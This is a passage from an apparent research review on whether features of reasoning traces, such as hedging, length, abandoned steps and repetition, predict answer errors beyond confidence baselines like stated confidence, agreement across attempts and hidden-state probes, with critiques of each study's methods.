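They also measured hedging, as the share of sentences in a trace that contain an expression such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". On Omni-MATH, its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correlation was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and Claude's was too small to distinguish from zero. The strongest of these correlations, −0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variance in correctness.

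Length could produce part of the pattern for single words, because a long trace is more likely to contain any given word. For both models on both benchmarks, words such as "not", "on" and "an" were linked to lower accuracy, and only "so" was linked to higher accuracy. Subject matter may also contribute. The 25 words most strongly linked to errors include "positions", "combination" and "constraints", which are common in discrete mathematics, where both models did about 20 percentage points worse than in algebra.

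Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from those 25 words whether an answer was correct. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its predictions were correct 68% of the time on Omni-MATH and 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. Adding trace length made its predictions worse. The words therefore seem to provide information beyond length, although a network that gets worse with an extra input is probably overfitting. The researchers also appear to have picked the words using all the answers, including the test answers, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

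Both models stated a confidence with every answer, but the study used it only as a rival predictor. A rule that predicted an error whenever a trace contained any of the five most harmful words had a correlation with actual correctness of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. For stated confidence, the correlations were 0.065 and 0.085. The comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the researchers converted each percentage into a prediction at random, so an answer given with 95% confidence had a 95% chance of being predicted correct. Since the models were nearly always confident, this method flagged only 35 of 517 wrong answers on Omni-MATH, along with 20 of 517 right ones. Predicting an error whenever confidence fell below a cut-off would have used the order of the scores and might have caught many more. As with length, the study did not hold stated confidence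 fixed, so it can't show whether words such as "guess" help predict errors beyond what stated confidence already predicts.

### Hedging when length is held fixed

Suppose right answers have traces of 1,000 words with 10 hedges, and wrong answers have traces of 3,000 words with 30. The hedge count separates the two groups perfectly, but so does length, and both groups have one hedge per 100 words. This overlap with length is the main challenge to hedging as a signal of error, and the likely reason that the AUROC of Althoubi's hedge count for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after residualising on length.

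In a second comparison, dividing the number of hedges by length weakened the signal less, lowering the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611. Althoubi treats this as further proof that hedging is only a proxy for length, but 0.611 is still above chance. Some of the remaining signal may also come from length, since models may hedge more densely in longer traces. Althoubi recommends that any study of a new signal also report how well length alone performs.

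Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, applied a stricter control to published traces from six open reasoning models, using regressions to compare right and wrong traces while holding trace length, problem and model fixed. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). On Cortes, a set of relational-reasoning problems, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but the interval ran from −0.82 to 2.45. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so there may have been too little data to detect a relationship.

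The H-ARC result shows that hedging is not always just a by-product of length. It doesn't show how useful hedging would be for finding errors, because right and wrong traces can overlap heavily even when their averages reliably differ, and Wang reports no AUROC. The models also failed most of these puzzles (one got 380 of 400 wrong), so the conditions were very different from those on MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B was about 95% accurate. Wang's study had no confidence baseline. Althoubi compared agreement alone with a combination of six signals that included agreement and hedging. On the four benchmarks not used to fit it, the combination gained nothing over agreement (−0.0003 on average). This test gives no sign that hedging adds anything to agreement on new kinds of question, though it doesn't isolate hedging.

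Hedges are even less informative in the answers that users see. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged how much doubt each answer expressed. Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the raters' scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. The AUROC is low because three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge and so scored the same as most right answers, which had none either.

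Removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0% but did not clearly change how often wrong answers contained a hedge (22.3% before and 27.3% after). The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so these results don't rule out a stronger signal in long traces. The hosting service returned no token probabilities, and the study had no other confidence score to use as a baseline.

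### Doubt, self-correction and a judge who knows the answer

Counting words misses doubt that a model expresses in other ways. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, instead had GPT-4o read 15,282 traces from 15 small open models and mark whether each of nine behaviours was present. The behaviours included acknowledging uncertainty, correcting an earlier step, testing alternative hypotheses, and what the researchers call confidence calibration, meaning that the certainty a trace expresses fits the strength of its reasoning. For each behaviour b they computed its lift:

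Lift(b) = P(right | b present) − P(right | b absent)

To control for question difficulty, they also had Qwen3-4B attempt 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each, and compared attempts at the same problem. The table gives both results in percentage points. The first column covers all text-only models, and the other two cover the versions of Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning training.

| Behaviour | Lift over all questions | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
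|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Across all questions, traces containing expressions of doubt were right less often. But when the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B attempted the same problem several times, the attempts containing doubt were as accurate as the others. In that model, doubt seems to indicate that a problem is hard, but not which attempts at it will fail. Someone looking for errors could still use it to find hard problems, if the confidence score doesn't already identify them.

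Expressions of doubt may also have become less useful for predicting errors as models changed. Across the benchmarks, 25% to 85% of traces from reasoning models contained expressions of uncertainty, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. When most traces contain them, their presence can't separate many right answers from wrong ones.

Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o marked confidence calibration as present and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, so the label may already contain much of the information it appears to predict. If two traces are equally tidy and equally sure but only one reaches the right answer, a judge with the answer key can tell that the other is overconfident, while a user can't.

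Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't solve this problem, because the judge had the answer for each of them. The ranking of behaviours also held among responses of similar complexity, but that doesn't solve it either. Nyandwi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against those of three other models and found moderate to substantial agreement on confidence calibration, but this agreement doesn't show how judges would label a trace without the answer. To measure what these behaviours add in practice, researchers would have to relabel the traces without the answer key and include each model's own confidence in the baseline.

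This bias probably affects the labels for uncertainty and self-correction less, because expressions of doubt and revised steps are visible in the text. But a judge who knows the answer may still be more likely to call a revision a correction when it leads to the right result.

### Abandoned steps and repetition

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked at how the steps of a trace fit together. Ten reasoning models answered 300 competition maths problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 16 times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then converted every trace into a graph of its steps and marked the attempts that the model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is

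failed-step fraction = (number of steps in abandoned attempts) / (number of all steps)

If a trace has 20 steps and five of them belong to a line of argument that the model drops, the fraction of failed steps is 0.25. A step can count as failed even if it is mathematically correct, and a trace with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

To control for the question, the researchers subtracted each question's average from both the failed-step fraction and correctness, then correlated what was left. They excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. A higher failed-step fraction went with more errors for all ten models on both sets of questions. Longer reasoning also went with more errors for most models, but less consistently. On maths, the correlations were clearest for harder problems.

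Feng and colleagues tested each measure separately. Their results show that the failed-step fraction predicts errors more consistently than length does, but they don't show how much it adds among traces of the same length. A regression with both measures could have estimated this from the same data. They also did not include a confidence baseline.

They also used the measures to choose among answers. For each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, they sampled 64 answers per model and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This was about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking at random, and picking the shortest trace generally gained less. They didn't test the obvious alternative of taking the most common answer. Counting how many of the 64 samples agree on an answer takes almost no extra computation, so a useful test would compare answers with the same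 agreement but different failed-step fractions.

Because a second model has to read every trace, some of the signal may come from that model's own assessment of the maths. Feng and colleagues tried to limit this by withholding the correct answers and asking Claude to extract the graph without judging the answer. Claude was also the weakest of their models at maths, so it is less likely to have simply solved the problems itself.

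Another experiment tested whether abandoned attempts cause errors. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, cut each off after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this first with the attempt deleted, then with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

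| Model | Abandoned attempt | Kept | Deleted | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempt helped every time, which suggests that failed attempts continue to influence a model after it abandons them. However, all these traces had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting any part of them might have helped. The experiment did not test removing an equally long stretch of successful reasoning.

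Studies disagree about whether a model that checks its work is more likely to be right. Feng and colleagues measured the share of each trace that re-reads, checks or undoes earlier material. For most models, a larger share went with more errors on the same question, but in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maths traces it went with fewer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared right and wrong traces on 28 elements of reasoning and found that the share devoted to verification was 2.1 percentage points smaller in wrong ones. Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction went with right answers. These results can all be true because the studies used different measures. One successful correction may fix an answer, whereas a trace that spends half its length going back over old steps is probably going wrong.

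Repetition is a simpler structural signal. In *TRACES* (2026), QwQ-32B's traces on MATH-500 problems contained an average of 15.88 loops when the answer was wrong and 4.83 when it was right. Longer traces would tend to contain more loops, just as they contain more hedges. Wang's analysis avoids this problem by measuring the share of five-word sequences that repeat. With length, problem and model held fixed, this share was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces on Cortes. On H-ARC it was slightly lower in wrong traces, though not clearly so. Repetition was the clearer sign of error on Cortes and hedging was the clearer sign on H-ARC, so an error predictor trained on either task might fail on the other.

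*ReasonOps* (2026) has a similar limit. It divides traces into reasoning operations and uses them to predict correctness on 33,209 traces from six benchmarks. It leaves out a seventh, BIG-Bench Hard, partly because the operations predicted correctness there barely better than chance. This omission makes the method look more general than it is.

### Short rationales for a label

Some explanations are a sentence or two justifying the model's answer, with no long reasoning trace behind them. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, tested whether such rationales reveal errors. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers were doing in transcripts of maths lessons, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning. They produced 30,300 labels with rationales. The researchers converted each rationale into weighted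 word counts and trained classifiers to predict from these alone whether the label matched the human experts' label.

The best classifier, a random forest, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.830 on 6,110 held-out labels. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.830 to 0.854, but the results show that 0.854 is the recall. The reported precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 54% of the test labels were in the class the forest was trained to identify, which appears to be the correct labels. If so, even a classifier that marked every label as correct would have an F1 of 0.70. The forest would also have caught about 76% of the incorrect labels and wrongly flagged about 15% of the correct ones.

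The study did not compare the forest with a confidence score, although all four models could have stated one with each label. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show what the rationales add beyond confidence.

A second missing baseline is the label itself. A rationale that contains "verbatim" almost reveals that the model chose "restating", and models may get some labels right much more often than others. The forest could have learned those differences without learning anything about the quality of the reasoning. Ahtisham and colleagues also trained separate forests for single labels, to adapt the method to each one, and these forests can't use differences between labels. Their reported F1 scores ranged from 0.46 for getting students to relate to one another's ideas to 0.86 for pressing for accuracy. F1 depends on how many labels of each kind are right, so these scores are hard to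 compare, but the method clearly works better for some labels than for others.

Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedges and fewer causal words such as "because" (0.12 per 100 words, against 0.18 for right labels). They were also longer for most types of label, so the baseline should have included length too. Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the hedges as a sign of the model's own uncertainty, but their example suggests that hedges can also come from the content of the lesson. In a rationale for a wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Here "might" is part of the explanation of volume and doesn't express doubt about the label. A classifier can still use such words to predict errors if they are more common when the label is wrong, but what it learns may apply only to lessons of this kind.

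Errors were also easier to detect in some models than in others. The random forest's F1 was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3, but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's rationales for wrong labels read more like its rationales for right ones. If so, the signal could weaken as models become more fluent.

### Wording can change the confidence score

How much the wording adds also depends on whether it has already influenced the confidence score. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* measured confidence by appending "So, the answer is" to a model's reasoning and taking the probability of the option the model chose. It then used regression to find phrases of up to five words that were associated with high or low confidence, across seven models and five sets of multiple-choice questions.

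Some results were expected, such as low confidence after "really stuck". Unexpectedly, "maybe", "perhaps" and phrases with "hmm" were associated with higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes were associated with lower confidence.

To test whether the phrases affect confidence, the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed for six of the seven models, for example from 0.415 to 0.334 for Nemotron and from 0.285 to 0.128 for Phi-4 mini. The instruction also changed how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.637 for Nemotron but fell from 0.604 to 0.566 for Qwen3.

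The researchers conclude that the phrases have a causal effect on confidence. But when they ran the opposite test and told these overconfident models to use the phrases, which should have made them more overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed for five of the seven. Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell from 66% to 24.5%, with a gap of 0.132, so its average confidence must have dropped sharply, to no more than 38%, even though the phrases were supposed to raise it. The experiment shows that instructions about wording can change a model's confidence and its answers, but it does not isolate the effect of the phrases.

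If hedges are associated with both wrong answers and high answer probabilities, they could be especially useful alongside answer probability, because they would tend to identify errors that it misses. Answer probability leaves much room for improvement, since without any instruction its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all seven models. But hedges were linked to errors mainly on open-ended problems and to high answer probabilities mainly on multiple-choice questions, in mostly different models. Althoubi's combination included hedging, answer probability and trace length, but comparing the whole combination with agreement doesn't show what hedging adds to the other two.

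## Does the gain survive stronger confidence measures and new data?

Features of an explanation often improve on a confidence score that takes little compute, but the improvement tends to shrink as the confidence score gets better. In the most direct test against agreement between a model's repeated attempts, a combination of measures that included the explanation's length and hedging gave no average improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks. Agreement can't detect errors that a model repeats in every attempt, and nobody seems to have shown that explanations can.

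### What better baselines cost

An explanation usually adds less when the confidence score is better, because less uncertainty about correctness remains and the score may already contain some of the explanation's information. The gain can occasionally grow if the score and the explanation together provide information about correctness that neither provides alone.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence measures on 200 maths problems answered by Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without reasoning training. The most accurate was a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's hidden states. The table lists the possible baselines, roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

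| Confidence measure | What it requires | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | Token probabilities from the provider | Not tested |
| Stated confidence | One short query | 0.674 |
| Probability of the whole response | Token probabilities for the full trace | 0.676 |
| Agreement over five attempts | Five full traces | 0.823 |
| Probe of hidden states | Access to the model's internals and graded answers for training | 0.953 |

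The probe needs little computation, but most users of commercial models cannot access the hidden states it requires. Its result here is also unusually good, since probes for four other models had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85 on held-out problems. Some of a probe's success may come from trace length, answer form and problem difficulty, which *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found also predict correctness. A baseline that includes a probe may therefore already contain much of the information that length would add.

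Yuan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words in the first step of each solution. Its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the hidden states at the same point, and they conclude that the hidden states contain evidence of errors that isn't visible in the text. But the comparison favours the probe, because hidden states also reflect the question, which the word classifier never saw, and because word frequencies can't show whether a step is mathematically sound.

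Users without access to hidden states may still benefit from probes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state the confidence that a probe would give. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 17.8 to 2.4 percentage points on familiar questions and from 54.2 to 11.3 on unfamiliar ones. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show how much better stated confidence became at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

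The usual alternative is to have the model answer the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. The next table shows average AUROCs from Del and colleagues for three open reasoning models. "Both" is the average of agreement and stated confidence.

| Baseline | Attempts | Maths | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
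| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two attempts with both measures beat eight attempts with either one. The second attempt raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.13, while adding trace length to stated confidence raised it by 0.03 to 0.05 for the reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested. The models and questions differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Trace length requires no further generation once the trace exists, so it can be worth using when a second attempt would take too much compute.

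*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested another signal that needs no extra model calls, using seven reasoning models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The signal is the number of hedges in a trace divided by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 6/3 = 2. Adding this ratio to stated confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.745 to 0.790. Adding trace length instead raised it to 0.775, and the difference between 0.790 and 0.775 was not statistically significant.

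Semantic entropy, which needed ten attempts, had an average AUROC of 0.741, so it ranked answers less well than one trace with its stated confidence. But Pandey and colleagues did not combine their ratio with semantic entropy, so the result doesn't show whether hedging improves the ranking when ten attempts are already available.

### Stated confidence as a baseline

Stated confidence is an easy baseline to improve on, partly because it may not mainly estimate correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence stated as a phrase predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model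 and benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC.

That gap could arise even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its stated confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it answers. Kumaran therefore used a regression to remove the part of stated confidence that the answer-token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the answer-token probability, the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69.

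For these models, an explanation that improves on predictions from stated confidence may only add information already in the answer-token probability. For reasoning models, neither measure is clearly better. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because a reasoning model's answer is often fixed long before the model writes the answer token. A good baseline for reasoning models should include both measures, but the studies that added length or hedging to stated confidence did not include token probabilities.

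Kumaran also trained a probe on Gemma 4 31B's hidden states from just after it answered. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, close to that of the three confidence scores combined, so a probe isn't always a stronger baseline than the scores a user can see.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, give a reason explanations might add little to confidence stated after reasoning. They had a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason at different lengths on 270 questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.851 after about 3,400 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then read only the reasoning and predicted the final answer. A score based on how widely GPT-4o-mini spread its probability over possible answers had an AUROC of 0.841.

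Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal is in the trace. But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ordered answers differently. Combining them might have worked better than using either alone. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions on its own.

### Uncertainty along the trace

Token probabilities provide a much richer baseline when researchers keep the whole sequence instead of averaging it. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked three kinds of uncertainty at each token, for both the next token and the final answer, which gave six curves per trace. They summarised each curve with five numbers: its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. They then used logistic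 regression on these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

On school maths problems, a classifier trained on uncertainty profiles, which track how uncertainty changes over a trace, had AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.807 for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty fell more steeply, and less evenly, in traces that led to right answers. Self-Certainty, a single average over the trace, had AUROCs between 0.491 and 0.728, but without the advantage of a trained classifier. For Qwen 3, the profiles did no better than Self-Certainty. On a set of logic puzzles, the profiles' AUROCs ranged from 0.519 to 0.799.

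Grünefeld and colleagues report that their confidence profiles scored higher than Zhao and colleagues' attribution graphs on school maths, 0.783 to 0.702, for the same Llama model. This does not show that a confidence measure outperforms one of the most detailed explanations available, because the profiles predicted whether the final answer was right, while the graphs predicted whether individual steps were. A fair test would compare an error predictor given only the profile with one given both the profile and the graph.

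Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network called NeuralConf on the sequence of token confidences alone. It never saw the question or any of the words. Stretches near the end of the trace separated right from wrong answers best, although Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.801 from the first 300 tokens. (For a school maths problem, 300 tokens may be most of the solution.)

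Whether a profile counts as confidence or as explanation affects how much credit the words get. Let U be the profile and W the words of the trace. The chain rule gives

I(T; U, W | S) = I(T; U | S) + I(T; W | S, U)

Suppose the profile alone adds 0.04 bits of information beyond the confidence score, the words alone add 0.03, and the two together add 0.05. The words then add only 0.01 bits if the baseline includes the profile and 0.03 if it doesn't, though the combined gain over the confidence score is 0.05 either way.

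The profile belongs in the baseline when testing whether the reasoning is worth reading, because a program can compute it without interpreting the text. It is closer to an explanation when an interface uses it to highlight the steps where the model was least certain, though it still doesn't show why the model was uncertain. The words may be more useful to users who can't see token probabilities, since forking tokens such as "maybe" partly mark the same uncertain points.

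### Six signals against agreement

Althoubi combined six signals in a linear formula fitted on MATH-500: agreement over eight attempts, a probe, the entropy of the answer tokens, their log-probability, trace length and the number of hedges. On the other four benchmarks, the formula's average AUROC was practically the same as that of agreement alone (−0.0003), but with MATH-500 included, the average was 0.0118 higher than for agreement alone.

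Fitting a formula to agreement alone would not change its ranking, so this is effectively the nested comparison the question requires. But the average hides a difference between models that reasoned and models that didn't. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, three of the four models that reasoned gained 0.014 to 0.030 from the combination, and the fourth lost 0.017. All four models without reasoning lost 0.002 to 0.039. With so few models this could be chance, but it fits Althoubi's finding that, for both sizes of Qwen3, agreement predicted errors less well with reasoning on than with it off, which leaves more for other signals to add.

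Any real gain probably came from the probe, which had the second-largest weight in every model. Hedging had almost no weight in most of them. This gives little support to the idea that surface features of the reasoning improve on agreement, at least in a linear formula fitted to one kind of problem. The content of the reasoning might still help, since two traces can have the same length and the same number of hedges even though only one contains a false step.

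*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed text features, such as whether hedging increases over the trace and whether different attempts share vocabulary at their midpoints. The resulting score, TRACT, matched or beat several agreement measures computed from the same ten traces. The paper did not test TRACT and agreement combined, and some of TRACT's features already measure agreement between traces.

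They also deleted the final answer or replaced it with the correct one, to test whether such scores depend on it. Many of the existing scores changed considerably, while TRACT was more stable. Before computing anything, TRACT discards the steps that state an answer, which largely explains its stability.

### Can confidence improve a vote?

Weighting votes by confidence didn't reliably help in any of Althoubi's 280 comparisons, mainly because it seldom changed the result. Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If six of eight attempts give 42 and two give 36, the weights for 36 would have to average more than three times those for 42 for 36 to win.

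A signal can fail this test and still help find errors, because it has to distinguish between attempts at the same question to improve a vote. If long traces indicate a hard question, all eight attempts may be long, and weighting by length will leave the vote unchanged. Someone choosing which questions to check could still use the length.

Such signals may exist. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut reasoning traces short and had the model regenerate the rest. The model reached its original answer again more often when the original trace was correct than when it was wrong. The average within-problem AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. This signal depends on the content of the trace, but it requires generating more text, and Althoubi did not test it.

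Liu and colleagues' NeuralConf did improve on majority voting. They used 128 attempts per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained NeuralConf on other questions from the same benchmark. Althoubi used eight attempts from larger models and simpler summaries of the token probabilities. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

### When the model or the questions change

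The direction of a signal's effect may depend on whether the model's reasoning is on. In Althoubi's formula for Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi concludes that high confidence in the answer token predicts a right answer in one mode and a wrong answer in the other. The weights don't quite show this, because each one describes a signal's effect with the other five held fixed. A log-probability that predicts right answers on its own could still have a negative weight when agreement is also in the formula. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi gives no margins of error for the weights.

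Even so, an error predictor trained with reasoning off could use the log-probability in the wrong direction once reasoning is on. Ye and Durrett's attribution forests failed in a similar way when they moved from planted sentences to ordinary questions. The performance of confidence measures also varies between datasets. For the larger Olmo-3 model, answer-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME.

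The formula mostly still ranked answers well on a new model family. When Althoubi fitted it on one family and tested it on another, five of six AUROCs were between 0.806 and 0.864, close to those of formulas fitted on the test family. The sixth, for a formula fitted on Gemma-3 and tested on Qwen3, was 0.728. Calibration transferred less reliably. On Olmo-3, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 34.3 percentage points with the Gemma-3 formula and 9.7 with Olmo-3's own. The cut-off for deciding which answers to check may therefore need resetting for each new model, even if the formula still ranks answers well.

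### Errors a model repeats every time

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can't detect an error that the model makes in every attempt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random attempts all give an answer with the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

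The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each column compares right answers with one kind of error.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| Probes of this model and a second model | 0.866 | 0.941 |

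Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors for having answers that don't vary between samples. Some right answers do vary, so they have higher semantic entropy than these errors, which pushes the method's AUROC below 0.5. The other methods also did worse on these errors, even though they don't measure agreement between answers.

Adding a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the second model may also help because it is more capable. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own probe.

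Comparing answers between models doesn't always help. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding disagreement between models raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on ambiguous questions from 0.645 to 0.750 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.764 to 0.753.

Reasoning seems to make repeated errors more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n attempts are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, this chance is

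C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If five attempts are wrong and four of them give the same answer, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The average also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase is not just a result of reasoning models failing on different problems. Reasoning also reduced the total number of errors.

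*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition of repeated errors, counting any case where at least two of three attempts gave the same wrong answer. Such errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for three of the four models tested. Disagreement between attempts had an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55 for detecting these errors.

Two of the models were diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. Darshan and colleagues recorded when the answer's tokens became fixed in these models and how confidence changed at that point. A classifier trained on these features from single attempts had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. In LLaDA, one of the two models, average confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This is the best evidence so far that a record of how a model produced one answer can help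 catch a repeated error. But like the profiles of Grünefeld and colleagues, the record consists of confidence values, not reasons.

None of the methods that Tan and colleagues or Darshan and colleagues compared uses attributions, similar training examples or written reasoning. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that the most direct way to detect a confident, repeated error is to compare the answer with outside evidence. An explanation could make that comparison easier. If a model labels 8,051 as prime on every attempt, the agreement between attempts doesn't reveal the error. If it also explained that no prime up to 79 divides 8,051, a reader could see that it stopped before trying 83, which is a divisor.

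A researcher could test surface features on such errors by taking only the questions on which all eight attempts gave the same answer, then comparing trace length and hedging between right and wrong answers. This would hold agreement constant. Althoubi has released the grades, lengths and hedge counts for every answer, so the comparison would not require running any model.

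## Does a checker that reads the reasoning catch more wrong answers?

Sometimes it does, but the reasoning can also lead a checker to accept wrong answers it would otherwise have rejected. In the closest published test, strong language models caught more of a small model's errors when they saw its reasoning traces, while weaker ones caught fewer. When the traces came from a stronger model, every checker accepted far more wrong answers. No published study seems to have measured how much a trace helps a checker that already knows the answering model's confidence.

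### The comparison

A verifier is a model that judges whether an answer is right, and the solver is the model that gave it. To find out what a trace adds, researchers can have a verifier judge the question and answer alone, then have the same verifier judge them again with the trace. If both judgments also use the solver's confidence S, the improvement is the trace's usable information:

I_V(Z → T | S, X, A) = H_V(T | S, X, A) − H_V(T | S, X, A, Z)

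Here X is the question, A the answer, Z the trace, and V the set of judgments this kind of verifier can make. The trace can help a real verifier, though not an ideal one, because checking a step is often easier than finding it.

A real verifier can also become less accurate when it is given the trace. Most studies prompt an existing language model instead of training one to use the trace, and that model may rely on the trace too much. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the trace contains nothing useful.

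### Training and scoring verifiers

An outcome verifier is trained on whole solutions, each labelled right or wrong by its final answer. A step-level verifier is trained on solutions in which people have marked individual steps as right or wrong, or at least marked the first wrong one. A generative verifier writes its own reasoning about a solution before judging it. It is often an ordinary language model prompted to do this.

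Outcome verifiers came first. Cobbe and colleagues trained them in 2021 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues reported that labels for each step were a better training signal than labels for final answers. Much recent work uses generative verifiers, which *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as more accurate than earlier verifiers that only output a score.

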